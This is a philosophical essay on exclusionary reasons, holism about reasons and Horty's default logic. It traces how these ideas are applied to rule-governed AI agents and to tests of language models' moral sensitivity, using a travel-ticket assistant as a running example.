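Joseph Raz introduced exclusionary reasons in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) with three cases. In one, a friend offers Ann a complicated investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She is too tired after a long day to trust her judgment, so she refuses, although she has found nothing wrong with the investment. In another, an officer orders a soldier, Jeremy, to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy strong reasons to disobey. Jeremy admits that the friend may have a point, but thinks that a soldier should obey even mistaken orders.

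Kiesewetter (2024) quotes the last case in full in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*. Colin has promised his wife that he will base decisions about their son's education only on the son's interests. If he chooses a private school, he won't be able to give up his job to write a book. Other parents may follow his example, including some who can't easily afford the fees. These are good reasons against the private school, but Colin has promised not to act on them.

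Raz thought that Ann, Jeremy and Colin each have a reason not to act for certain other reasons. He called this a second-order reason because it concerns other reasons. A first-order reason counts directly for or against an action. Ann's tiredness, for example, is not a first-order reason against investing, because it does not make the investment any worse.

An order usually gives the soldier a new first-order reason to take the van and excludes some of his reasons for refusing. Raz called this combination a protected reason. *Requiem for a Concept* (Moore 2023) says that Raz used the idea to distinguish orders from requests and threats. A friend's request also gives you a new reason, but you may still weigh it against your reasons for refusing. The same is true of a threat, even though people who give in often say they had no choice.

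Protected reasons can also explain how a trivial obligation can bind someone. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch. You are a bit tired, and a neighbour has invited you to brunch. You may have more reason overall to go to the brunch, but the promise excludes tiredness and the brunch as reasons for breaking it. It doesn't exclude an elderly relative's urgent need for help, so you may miss the lunch for that. The promise also doesn't require you to have any particular motive for keeping it, so there is nothing wrong with going because you enjoy your friend's company.

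### Whether exclusion is only a large weight

Raz argued that an exclusionary reason prevails because it is a reason not to act on the reasons it excludes, not because it outweighs them, so it would still prevail if they were weightier. This was his reply to the common objection that an exclusionary reason is just a very weighty one.

The ticket case can show how this differs from weighing. Suppose the user's promise to follow the travel rules has a weight of 70 as a first-order reason. The user also has a bad back, and only passengers with flexible tickets can reserve a seat. Suppose the employer's ban excludes savings as a reason for breaking it, but not reasons of health. The table shows which ticket the assistant should buy, depending on what favours the flexible one:

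| Reasons for the flexible ticket | If the ban only has a weight of 70 | If the ban also excludes savings |
|---|---|---|
| A saving of 33 | Fixed | Fixed |
| A saving of 180 | Flexible | Fixed |
| A reserved seat worth 80 | Flexible | Flexible |
| A saving of 33 and a reserved seat worth 60 | Flexible | Fixed |

No single weight for the ban can produce the results in the last column. The ban would need a weight of more than 180 to defeat a saving of 180, but it would then also defeat the reserved seat worth 80. In the bottom row, the saving and the seat together are worth 93, which is more than 70. But if the ban excludes the saving, only the seat's 60 counts, so the assistant should buy the fixed ticket.

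The critic could point out that most people would think the user could break the rule if the saving were large enough to rescue the user from bankruptcy. Raz allowed exclusionary reasons to have a limited scope, so the ban might exclude only ordinary savings. This brings back some of the weighing, because someone has to decide how large a saving must be to fall outside the scope. But exclusion still matters below that limit, since an ordinary saving can't combine with a health reason to justify breaking the rule.

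### Not acting on a reason and not thinking about it

Another objection is that an exclusionary reason is only a reason to distrust one's own judgment. This fits Ann's case well, since her tiredness is evidence that any conclusion she reaches tonight may be wrong, and that might be enough to explain why she shouldn't act on it. Moore says something similar about expert advice, which Raz at one time also counted as exclusionary. A forecast of rain only gives you a reason to believe that you will get wet, and getting wet was already a reason against a picnic.

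Colin may know exactly how much he wants to write his book and how little the private school would benefit his son. His promise would still exclude the book as a reason, so at least some exclusionary reasons don't depend on distrust of the agent's judgment.

Raz also denied that an exclusionary reason is a reason not to think about something. He saw no objection to someone in Ann's position working through the arguments for fun, as long as she didn't trust her judgment enough to act on it. Exclusion therefore differs from the filter in a planning agent, which saves effort by keeping some options out of deliberation. The assistant may calculate the saving of 33 and would do well to mention it, because the user could then ask the employer for an exception. But the saving shouldn't be the assistant's reason for buying the flexible ticket.

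On Raz's view, the saving remains a perfectly good reason even though the ban excludes it. He thought this explained the regret people often feel in such cases. Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* describes a judge who must impose a minimum sentence although the details of the case favour leniency. The judge follows the rule but regrets the sentence, which would be odd if the rule had cancelled the reasons for leniency.

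Raz made the same point with a case that Heuer discusses. A parent like Colin tries to choose the best school for the child, but misjudges and picks one that happens to suit the parent instead. Raz said this parent is lucky and the child is perhaps unlucky. The parent could not be lucky if the promise had stopped the parent's own interests from mattering.

### Whether it is rational to disregard a valid reason

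If the excluded reasons keep their force, disregarding them can look irrational. Many philosophers accept what Kiesewetter calls the Balancing View, that you ought to do something if and only if your reasons for doing it outweigh your reasons for any alternative. Suppose Colin's reasons on balance favour a state school, but only because of the book. On a common reading of Raz, Colin ought to choose the private school anyway, which would make the Balancing View false.

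Kiesewetter defends the Balancing View by distinguishing two situations. In some cases, an agent can do what the balance of reasons supports without acting for an excluded reason. For example, Colin might choose the state school because his son would have friends there. His promise then restricts why he chooses the school, not which school he ought to choose. In other cases, the agent can't comply with both the exclusionary reason and the reason that tips the balance. Kiesewetter argues that the exclusionary reason is always defeated in such cases. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, goes further and argues that deliberation never requires exclusionary reasons.

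Raz's theory of authority suggests one answer to these doubts. He thought someone has authority over you when obeying them makes you more likely to do what your reasons support than relying on your own judgment would. If you disobey whenever you think you have found an exception, you may lose that advantage, because you will sometimes be wrong. This justifies a general habit of obedience, but it is less convincing when you can be certain the order is a mistake. The assistant, for instance, can calculate the expected saving as well as the employer can.

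Adams has an answer that applies even when people have good judgment. In American criminal trials, a jury may not use a confession that the police obtained illegally. This rule holds even if the confession is excellent evidence and the jurors are very good at assessing it, because the court wants a verdict that respects the defendant's rights. Similarly, Colin's wife wants a decision made for their son's sake, and she would gain little from a promise that Colin could break whenever he wanted something else badly enough.

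This seems to show that disregarding a valid reason can be rational, at least when weighing it each time would undermine something worth protecting. A defender of the Balancing View could reply that rights and trust are themselves weighty reasons. Their weight may explain why people should adopt a rule or make a promise, but someone who reconsiders whenever a strong enough reason comes along has not really adopted the rule.

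Adams rejects Raz's account of how exclusion works because that account concerns people's motives. If you promise to pick someone up at the airport, you promise to be there, not to have or avoid certain motives. People also can't simply choose which of their reasons will move them. On Adams's account, an excluded reason doesn't count towards a certain kind of choice, whatever the agent's motives are.

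Adams distinguishes this from undercutting, in which a change in the facts removes a reason's force. If a tasty burger contains something rotten, its taste is no longer a reason to eat it. If Kelly is a vegetarian, the burger is still tasty, but its taste doesn't count towards Kelly's choice. In the ticket case, free exchanges would undercut the saving, because a flexible ticket would no longer be cheaper on average. The ban doesn't change the saving, but excludes it as a reason for buying the ticket.

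### Dancy's holism

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a fact that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even count the other way. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, gives the example of breaking the law. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it. But if a law interferes with people's private lives, the fact that an act would break it may be a reason to do it in protest.

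Dancy thinks reasons for belief work in the same way. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose you know you have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. If something then looks red to you, that is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy infers that it would be strange if moral reasons were different.

*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a handout for a Harvard philosophy seminar, notes that some philosophers would resist this example. They could say that the red appearance is still a reason to believe that the thing is red, but that your knowledge about the drug outweighs it. Dancy's description seems better, because if the drug reliably swaps the two colours, the red appearance is evidence that the thing is blue.

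A holist has to explain why the same fact can count differently in different cases. Dancy answers that some facts affect reasons without being reasons themselves. The first three examples below come from the handout, and the last is from the ticket case.

| Role | What the fact does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enabler | Allows another fact to be a reason | Nobody forced you to make a promise, so having made it is a reason to keep it |
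| Disabler | Stops another fact from being a reason | Your friend stole a book from the library and lent it to you, so having borrowed it from your friend is no reason to return it to your friend |
| Intensifier | Makes a reason stronger | Someone needs help, and you are the only other person around |
| Attenuator | Makes a reason weaker | The client who has asked to move the meeting often asks for changes but rarely insists |

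When somebody needs help, being the only other person around strengthens your reason to help them, but it is not a reason to do anything if nobody needs help. Similarly, if you promised someone a lift, the fact that nobody forced you to promise allows the promise to count in favour of driving them, but doesn't itself count in favour of it.

A disabler stops a fact from being a reason, whereas an exclusionary reason, as Raz understood it, leaves the fact a reason but excludes acting on it. If the railway starts exchanging fixed tickets for free, the client's request is no longer a reason to buy the flexible ticket, and the assistant has nothing to regret when it buys the fixed one. Under the employer's ban, the request is still a reason, so the user loses something by obeying. If the employer later drops the ban, the assistant should go back to the request, but it need not do so while exchanges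 are free.

### The generalist reply

Generalists hold that moral thinking depends on principles, and many of them think that a reason always counts in the same direction once we describe it fully. On this view, "I promised" is only part of a reason. The whole reason might be "I freely promised to do something that isn't immoral", which always counts in favour of keeping the promise. Likewise, you have a reason to return a borrowed book if the person who lent it to you rightfully owns it.

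Dancy objects that these descriptions mix up different roles. When you keep a promise, your reason is that you made it, not that nobody forced you to make it. He thinks the longer description only guarantees that it contains a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) adds the worry that, if reasons were large collections of facts, the same reason would rarely occur twice, and it would be hard to see how people could act for it.

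Dancy also suspects that the descriptions would grow until they were useless for making decisions. The handout's reply is that it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of his examples. This is a fair point about promises and borrowed books, but it is less reassuring about the tickets, where the railway's exchange policy, the client's offer to pay and a change to a video call can each alter how the request bears on the choice.

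Some generalists instead divide reasons into basic ones, which never vary, and others that depend on them. On this view, the client's request is a dependent reason, because it matters only through its effect on what the user will pay. The cost could still be a basic reason, one that always counts in the same direction. *Ethics without reasons?*, a discussion of Dancy's book, objects that his examples all involve reasons that aren't ultimate. It also suggests that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action.

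Dancy doubts that even kindness always counts in favour of an act. It would be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but he thinks this is no reason to do it. The suffering example is harder for him to dismiss. But the holism he defends in the encyclopedia allows a few reasons that always count the same way. He denies only that morality depends on having enough of them.

### Why a fixed list of relevant facts would not be enough

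If holism is true, an agent cannot reliably choose well by adding up a fixed list of relevant facts. A list for buying tickets might include the fares, any request from the client to move the meeting, and the employer's rules. But the client's request can be a strong reason, a weak one or none at all, depending on facts that may not be on the list. Adding those facts would not be enough, because other facts may disable or intensify them in turn. Even if every reason on the list were basic and never varied, the agent would still have to work out which of the facts it knew bore on those reasons.

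Relevance may still follow rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a finite set of principles might specify when each fact is a reason and what would disable it. Kant, for example, arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the act is consistent with the moral law. This principle is perfectly general, but it lets the importance of happiness vary from case to case. Some generalists argue that people could not reliably make good moral judgments in new situations unless the number of reasons, enablers and defeaters was finite.

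Many of Dancy's allies hold that no finite statement could cover when a fact is a reason, and that no finite rule covers how reasons combine into an overall verdict. According to the encyclopedia, Berker (2007) argues in *Particular Reasons* that these two claims together leave them without a coherent idea of what it is for a fact to count in favour of an act. If Berker is right, an agent could perhaps replace the list with rules that have exceptions, of the kind logicians have tried to write down.

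Even without such rules, a list can be useful as a reminder. Dancy accepts that experience teaches people what to look out for. A fact that mattered last time is worth checking again, but it would be a mistake to assume that it must matter now. A checklist could prompt the assistant to look for a request from the client, but the assistant would still have to check whether the railway's exchange policy had made the request irrelevant.

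## A logic for deciding which reasons bind

The philosopher John Horty has stated rules with exceptions precisely enough for a computer to apply them. His *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) bases a theory of reasons on default logic, a nonmonotonic logic of the kind that researchers developed for the frame problem. The theory gives an agent a procedure for deciding which of its reasons should settle a choice when they conflict.

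*The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) explains why weighing reasons isn't enough. Suppose you have promised to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you see your friend Max drowning in a canal. You have to weigh the promise against the rescue only if you can't do both, so you first need to settle whether you can. That may depend on further reasons, such as what you know about the buses. A fact can also undercut a reason without outweighing it, as when you learn that the person who told you something is unreliable.

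### Facts, rules and priorities

A default theory consists of facts, default rules and a priority ordering. A default rule leads from a fact to a conclusion, which the agent should accept unless something defeats the rule. The ordering ranks some rules above others, perhaps because they are more specific or come from a higher authority. For example, the rule that penguins don't fly has priority over the rule that birds fly because it is more specific.

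The ticket case needs two rules:

- Rule 1: the client has asked to move the meeting → buy the flexible ticket
- Rule 2: the employer forbids flexible tickets → don't buy the flexible ticket

Rule 2 has priority. The facts are that the client has asked, that the employer forbids flexible tickets, and that the assistant must buy exactly one of the two tickets.

Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, calls any set of rules that an agent might rely on a scenario. With two rules there are four scenarios, including the empty one. To test a scenario, the agent takes the facts, adds the conclusions of the rules in the scenario, and sorts all its rules using these definitions:

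- A rule is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and those conclusions.
- A rule is conflicted if the opposite of its conclusion follows from them.
- A rule is defeated if a triggered rule with higher priority has a contrary conclusion.
- A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario S is proper if it contains exactly the rules that it makes binding:

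S = Binding(S)

Horty also requires the conclusions to be grounded in the facts, because otherwise a rule from A to A would pass this test without any evidence for A. The ticket rules meet this condition because both of their premises are facts.

### Testing the ticket rules

Both rules are triggered in all four scenarios, so the results depend on conflict and defeat.

| Scenario | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
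|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | No |
| Rule 1 only | Rule 2 | Rule 1 | None | No |
| Rule 2 only | Rule 1 | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Yes |
| Both rules | Both | Rule 1 | None | No |

An assistant that relied on rule 1 alone would be ignoring rule 2, a stronger rule against buying the flexible ticket. Rule 2 defeats rule 1, so rule 1 isn't binding in the scenario that contains only rule 1. The only proper scenario is the one that contains only rule 2, which is binding there. Since the assistant must buy one of the tickets, it should buy the fixed one.

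Now suppose the user's manager approves a flexible ticket for this trip. We can add this approval to the facts, along with a third rule:

- Rule 3: the manager has approved the purchase → exclude rule 2

An excluded rule can't be triggered. In the scenario with rules 1 and 3, rule 3 excludes rule 2, so rule 2 can't defeat rule 1. Rules 1 and 3 are both binding, the scenario is proper, and the assistant should buy the flexible ticket. The old scenario with rule 2 alone is no longer proper, because it leaves out rule 3, which is binding because nothing opposes it. Adding rule 3 doesn't make it proper, because rule 3 then excludes rule 2. Of the eight possible scenarios, only the one with rules 1 and 3 is proper.

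The approval alone doesn't favour the flexible ticket. If the client had never asked to move the meeting, only rule 3 would bind, and the assistant could choose either ticket.

### Exclusion and priority

Some philosophers think that excluding a reason just means reducing its weight to zero. Horty once developed a version of this idea in which a rule is excluded when its priority falls below a threshold. But excluding a rule would then also exclude every weaker rule. In the ticket case, the manager's approval would exclude rule 1 along with rule 2, and the client's request would no longer favour the flexible ticket.

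Horty shows that this result is only sometimes right. Suppose a captain orders you to do something, a major orders you not to, and a colonel tells you to ignore the major. The captain's order still stands, although a captain ranks below a major. But suppose one mathematician claims to have proved a conjecture, a more reliable one claims to have refuted it, and a third, the most reliable, tells you that the second is too unreliable to trust. You should ignore the first mathematician as well. Horty's logic treats exclusion separately from priority, so it can represent both cases, though the mathematicians' case needs an extra premise.

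This separation also allows a weaker rule to exclude a stronger one. That would be a mistake in the army, where a captain can't cancel a major's orders, and it could be a mistake for the assistant too. If rule 3 applied to an approval from anybody, a colleague's email could cancel the employer's policy, so whoever writes the rule has to specify which managers can give approval.

Horty's account of exclusion also differs from Raz's. Horty defines a reason as the premise of a triggered rule, so the employer's ban stops being a reason once the manager's approval excludes it, whereas Raz would still count the ban as a reason.

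### When two rules have the same rank

If neither ticket rule has priority, neither can defeat the other. A scenario containing just one of the rules makes only that rule binding, because the other rule conflicts with its conclusion. Both scenarios are proper, so the logic supports two incompatible choices. Horty's example is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he wasn't.

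Horty considers three responses. The agent could pick one proper scenario arbitrarily and act on it. It could accept whatever follows from at least one proper scenario. That rule would be absurd for beliefs, since the agent would believe both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he is not, but it makes more sense for obligations, which can really conflict. Or the agent could accept only what follows from every proper scenario, so the assistant could conclude only that it must buy one of the two tickets.

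An agent that accepts conflicting obligations has to be careful about combining them. Nair and Horty show that two plausible principles can together produce absurd obligations. The first is that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails, and the second is that if you ought to do each of two compatible things, you ought to do both. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. By the first principle, you ought to meet Sam or throw him into a canal. Combined with the obligation not to meet him, this implies that you ought to throw him into a canal. An agent can avoid this result by accepting whatever follows from at least one proper scenario, as long as it never combines conclusions from different scenarios.

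Accepting only what follows from every scenario can also be risky. Suppose your parents have half a million dollars each. Your brother says you will get your mother's money and he will get your father's. Your sister says you will get your father's money and she will get your mother's. You will inherit half a million dollars in either scenario, so you might put down a large deposit on a yacht, knowing you would lose the deposit if you couldn't pay the balance. But at least one sibling must be wrong, and perhaps both are. Horty leaves open how to tell when such conclusions are safe.

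An agent can sometimes break a tie by reasoning about how to rank its reasons. For instance, one company document might rank the travel policy above client requests, and a newer one might rank it below. If another rule gives newer documents priority, the assistant can conclude that client requests rank higher and choose a ticket on that basis.

### What a ranking leaves out

The ordering compares rules one at a time, so two weaker reasons can't defeat a stronger one together unless someone adds a rule for the combination. Nair and Horty list how reasons add up among the topics that existing theories treat inadequately or not at all.

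The rules also don't account for how likely or how costly an outcome is. Rule 1 favours the flexible ticket whenever the client asks to move the meeting, whether the request makes a move 70% or 30% likely. At 30% the fixed ticket is cheaper on average, so the rule would favour the wrong ticket.

Some theories have no proper scenario. This can happen when one rule recommends an act but a stronger rule forbids that act once the agent concludes that it should do it. Finding the proper scenarios can also take a lot of computation, because each extra rule doubles the number of scenarios. *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (2011) notes that some problems about default theories are intractable in general but become tractable if the rules meet a condition that rules out certain circular dependencies.

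### Learning rules from correction

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) uses Horty's logic to constrain a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated grid. People wander around the grid and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes them into the water.

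In the main example, one rule requires the agent to wait if someone is on the bridge, and another requires it to rescue anyone who is drowning. At each step, the program identifies the morally relevant facts, checks which obligations the agent can't fulfil together, and computes the proper scenarios. If there are several, it picks one at random. It then blocks every action that doesn't fit the obligations in that scenario, and the agent chooses from the rest.

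The agent starts without any rules and learns them from a "moral judge", who tells it what it should have done and why. Suppose the agent knows both rules but not how they rank. It sees one person on the bridge and another drowning beyond it, and happens to choose the scenario in which it waits. The judge says it should have rescued the person in the water because they were drowning. The program adds this rule if the agent doesn't already have it, and ranks it above every rule in the scenario the agent chose. The next time this conflict arises, the agent will rescue the drowning person.

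This was a worked example, and Baum and colleagues left the evaluation for later. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built such an agent and measured its behaviour. The agent used separate neural networks for delivering packages, rescuing people and avoiding collisions on the bridge. The judge was a program that already contained the two rules and their ranking, and the agent learned the rules and the ranking during 100 episodes of feedback. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can recover a consistent set of rules from corrections, but not whether people would give consistent corrections.

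Dargasz compared this agent with a single policy network trained on a combined reward for deliveries and ethical behaviour. The table gives results from 1,000 test episodes in each setting. For the last two rows, Dargasz trained both agents in one version of the grid and tested them in another.

| Test | Reason-based agent | Single learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same grid as in training | 631 rescues in 631 episodes with a fall; 44 pushes | 874 rescues in 874 episodes with a fall; no pushes |
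| People fall in at a new place | 99 rescues in 396 episodes with a fall; no pushes | 61 rescues in 791 episodes with a fall; 7 pushes |
| A person blocks the other bridge | 1,000 deliveries; 438 pushes | 477 deliveries; 195 pushes |

The single policy did better in the grid where it was trained. It had learned that there was enough time to let the bridge clear before rescuing anyone from the water. It had also learned where people would fall in, and waited there. The reason-based agent had learned to put the rescue first, so it pushed someone in each of the 44 episodes where its obligations conflicted, and in no others.

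Dargasz regards the single policy's solution as overfitting, because it depended on how long people could stay afloat in that simulation. That is a good reason not to use the policy elsewhere without more training. But a person who knew there was time would also have waited, and the reason-based agent couldn't use that knowledge.

This limitation mattered more when Dargasz made the outcomes random. Each collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person in, and every episode started with one person on the bridge and another in the water. When someone in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent made 761 rescues in 1,000 episodes and pushed people in 456 times. At 30%, it made only 413 rescues and still pushed people in 450 times. Its ranking stayed the same although rescues had become much less likely to succeed. Dargasz accepts that such an agent should in principle be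 able to consider likely consequences.

The single policy has no matching results because the method Dargasz used to train it doesn't work in random environments. The claim that ranked reasons carry over better to such environments therefore rests on an argument about the design, without a measured comparison.

In the other changed settings, both agents did badly. The reason-based agent's rules still applied, but its networks had learned where people used to be. When a person blocked the other bridge, the collision network didn't detect the danger, so the agent walked into the person without registering any conflict between its obligations. The modular design made some repairs easier. When people began falling in at a new place, Dargasz had to replace only the rescue network, whereas the single policy needed recalculated reward weights and complete retraining. When the blocked bridge changed,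 the collision and delivery networks both needed retraining.

### From a fact to a permitted action in GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a more general design that can contain almost any agent, including a language model. They object to agents that use one opaque policy both to pursue a goal and to respect ethical limits. It is hard to tell why such an agent acted as it did, or to test one of these functions without the other. GRACE separates them:

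- The Moral Module applies default rules to the facts and works out which types of action are permissible.
- The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent, which chooses the most useful action of a permissible type.
- The Guard checks the chosen action and blocks it if it isn't permissible.
- The Moral Advisor, which could be a person or a committee, corrects the system from outside.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with a rule to protect private data and a rule to follow a patient's explicit wishes, which has priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The system handles the message as follows:

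1. The Moral Module classifies the patient's location as private. The only rule this triggers is the one about protecting data, so the module permits only actions that protect the location.
2. The Decision-Making Module can't alert the emergency services without revealing the location, so it does nothing.
3. The Guard confirms that doing nothing protects the data.
4. The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable.
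5. The Moral Module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the rule about private data.

The patient then sends a similar message but asks the assistant not to intervene. This triggers all three rules. The duty to report defeats the duty to protect the location, but it isn't ranked against the patient's wish. The Moral Module therefore permits the assistant either to report the danger or to follow the wish. In the example, the Decision-Making Module decides to report the danger by telephone, and the Guard can block the call if the number isn't an emergency number.

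The advisor's correction did not cover a slightly different case. The first message expressed no wish, so the system did not have to rank the new rule against the rule about wishes. It would still have been allowed to do nothing about the second message, even though the advisor had just criticised it for doing nothing about the first.

Under Horty's definitions, the duty to report defeats the duty to protect the location whenever both are triggered, even in the scenario where the assistant follows the patient's wish and reports nothing. This leads to another odd result, because in that scenario the assistant has no binding duty to keep the location private even though it no longer needs to reveal it.

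These demonstrations show how the design is meant to work. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for language models, but have not yet measured how reliably the full system follows its rules, how much usefulness it loses, or how well it learns from human advisors.

In the ticket case, a similar system would remove the flexible row from the decision table while the employer's ban was binding, without weighing the expected saving of 33 against the ban. Once the manager approved the purchase, the Decision-Making Module could compare 123 with 90 and buy the flexible ticket.

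### What people still have to supply

Horty's logic doesn't determine which facts are reasons or how they rank, so somebody has to decide. Nair and Horty compare this to ordinary logic, which doesn't determine which premises are true. Dargasz suggests involving ethicists and starting with a few widely accepted rules, but acknowledges it is unclear who should have the authority to act as judge.

The system must also recognise the facts that trigger its rules. In the bridge simulation, the program labels them for the agent. A therapy assistant would have to classify what patients write, and if it missed a veiled reference to self-harm, it would not apply the rule about reporting. Whether language models can recognise such facts reliably is an empirical question.

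Even a well-meant correction can teach the wrong ranking. Suppose the assistant hasn't learned how to rank the ticket rules and picks the fixed ticket at random. The user complains that it should have bought the flexible one because the client had asked to move the meeting. In fact the manager had approved the flexible ticket, but the user doesn't mention this. Under Baum and colleagues' procedure, the assistant would rank the client's request above the employer's policy and break the policy on the next trip. If it had already learned the opposite ranking, the correction would contradict it, and Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research.

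Explicit rules let the user find such a mistake. The assistant could explain that it bought the flexible ticket because it ranks client requests above the travel policy, and the user could reply that the manager had approved only the first purchase. Somebody could then correct the ranking and add rule 3. A single learned policy like the one Dargasz trained has no separate rule to correct, so the developers would have to change the rewards, retrain the network and check what else had changed.

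An explanation of this kind covers only the reasoning that produced the obligation. The judge in Dargasz's simulation expected the agent to stay still while someone was on the bridge. The collision network had learned only to avoid walking into people, so the agent kept moving onto the bridge while people were on it. Its stated obligation matched the judge's, so a user who read it would not have known that the agent would behave differently.

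## How well language models pick out the facts that matter

Researchers have mostly used short moral cases, called vignettes, to test whether language models can recognise the facts that moral rules depend on. They call the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation moral sensitivity. They have studied this ability in some detail, but an assistant also needs to pick out relevant facts that aren't moral matters, such as the fares and the client's request.

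### Tidy cases and untidy ones

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide moral competence into five abilities. They gave six language models and a group of lay people the same vignettes, and asked them to do five things for each one:

1. List up to five morally relevant features of the situation.
2. Divide 100 points among the features according to their importance.
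3. Give a reason why each feature matters.
4. Decide what should be done.
5. Identify any further information that might be relevant.

Two experiments used 12 vignettes each. The first used published vignettes, such as one about Emma, a reviewer who finds a new product "subpar and potentially harmful to users" and must decide whether to criticise it publicly or keep quiet to stay on good terms with the company. The vignette states the conflict explicitly and contains almost nothing irrelevant. Readers also tend to assume that every detail in a short story is there for a reason.

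The second experiment used new vignettes that gave the reader less help. In one, Ethan inspects a home for a cat rescue on a warm day after rain. The three children in the home are thin and wear threadbare clothes, and boxes and bags cover the floor. A train passes and dogs bark. Ethan reports that the home isn't suitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The vignette never uses a word like "neglect", so the reader has to realise that the important question is about the children.

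Kilov and colleagues recruited 590 people to judge the answers in the first experiment and 586 in the second. Each judge compared pairs of answers to the same vignette and chose the better one for each of the five abilities. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then turned these choices into a score for each system. The difference between two scores gives the chance that a judge will prefer one system's answer to the other's:

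P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The lay people's score is fixed at 0, so a model with a score of −0.35 would win about 41% of its comparisons with them, and one with 0.33 would win about 58%. The table gives the scores for identifying relevant features, with the matching win percentages in brackets.

| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
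| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than the lay people at any of the five abilities. On the new vignettes, three of the six models did significantly worse at identifying relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting them. No model differed significantly from the lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The models seem to have had trouble finding the relevant facts but not reasoning about them.

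### How much the comparison can show

These differences are small. Even Claude's answers would beat the lay people's about two times in five. The judges also disagreed a good deal. On average, nearly three-quarters of them chose the more popular answer in each comparison, but if eight people chose between two answers at random, the more popular one would still get about 64% of the votes on average.

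The lay people's answers weren't typical either, because Kilov and colleagues collected several for each vignette and used the best one, but took each model's first answer. This makes the models' success on the published vignettes more impressive and their failure on the new ones less serious.

It is also unclear how well the judges could recognise a good answer. The second experiment included answers by professional moral philosophers, who scored no higher than the lay people on any of the five abilities. Lay people may reason about such cases as well as philosophers do, or the judges may have missed the difference. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay by Lazar, one of the researchers, says that irrelevant factors such as length and style often sway judges of this kind.

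The new vignettes contained more irrelevant detail, but they also used less loaded language, and the models couldn't have seen them in training. The two sets also had different people writing and judging the answers. So we can't tell how much the irrelevant detail contributed to the decline. Twelve cases about family, friends and work are also too few to represent morality in general, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are well out of date.

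Several models looked better than people on tidy cases but lost that advantage on untidy ones, so a test that uses only tidy cases may overestimate the models.

Most tests use tidy cases. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one of the papers tested the models' verdicts, but only 23 tested moral sensitivity, some only indirectly. Three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Only one required models to extract the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information.

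### Right answers and right reasons

A model can reach a correct verdict without considering the relevant facts. In a February 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Their co-author Joshua May explains in the UAB Reporter (2026) that performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them based on morally relevant considerations. For example, an assistant that always buys the cheapest ticket will obey the employer's ban on flexible tickets without considering it.

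One way to tell the difference is to change the details of a case. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine if you are planning a surprise party. A competent model should change its judgment when it learns about the party, but not when it learns the day of the week. Similarly, the assistant's choice should be able to change if the manager approves a flexible ticket, but not if the seats are blue.

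The wording and format of the question should vary too. Haas and colleagues mention a study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. May doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

### The same case with and without distractions

A larger test by some of the same researchers makes half of this comparison, with results much more favourable to the models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate a set of 1,000 vignettes called MORPH-1K. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each vignette, both in its original form and with distractions: a short emotional story before the vignette, irrelevant details added to it, or an unrelated chat history.

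The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This test compares each vignette with a version of itself, which avoids a major weakness of the earlier test. It also needs no human judges, since a program measures how similar the two lists are in meaning. According to Lazar, the distractions did throw off a model with only half a billion parameters, so the test can detect at least some failures.

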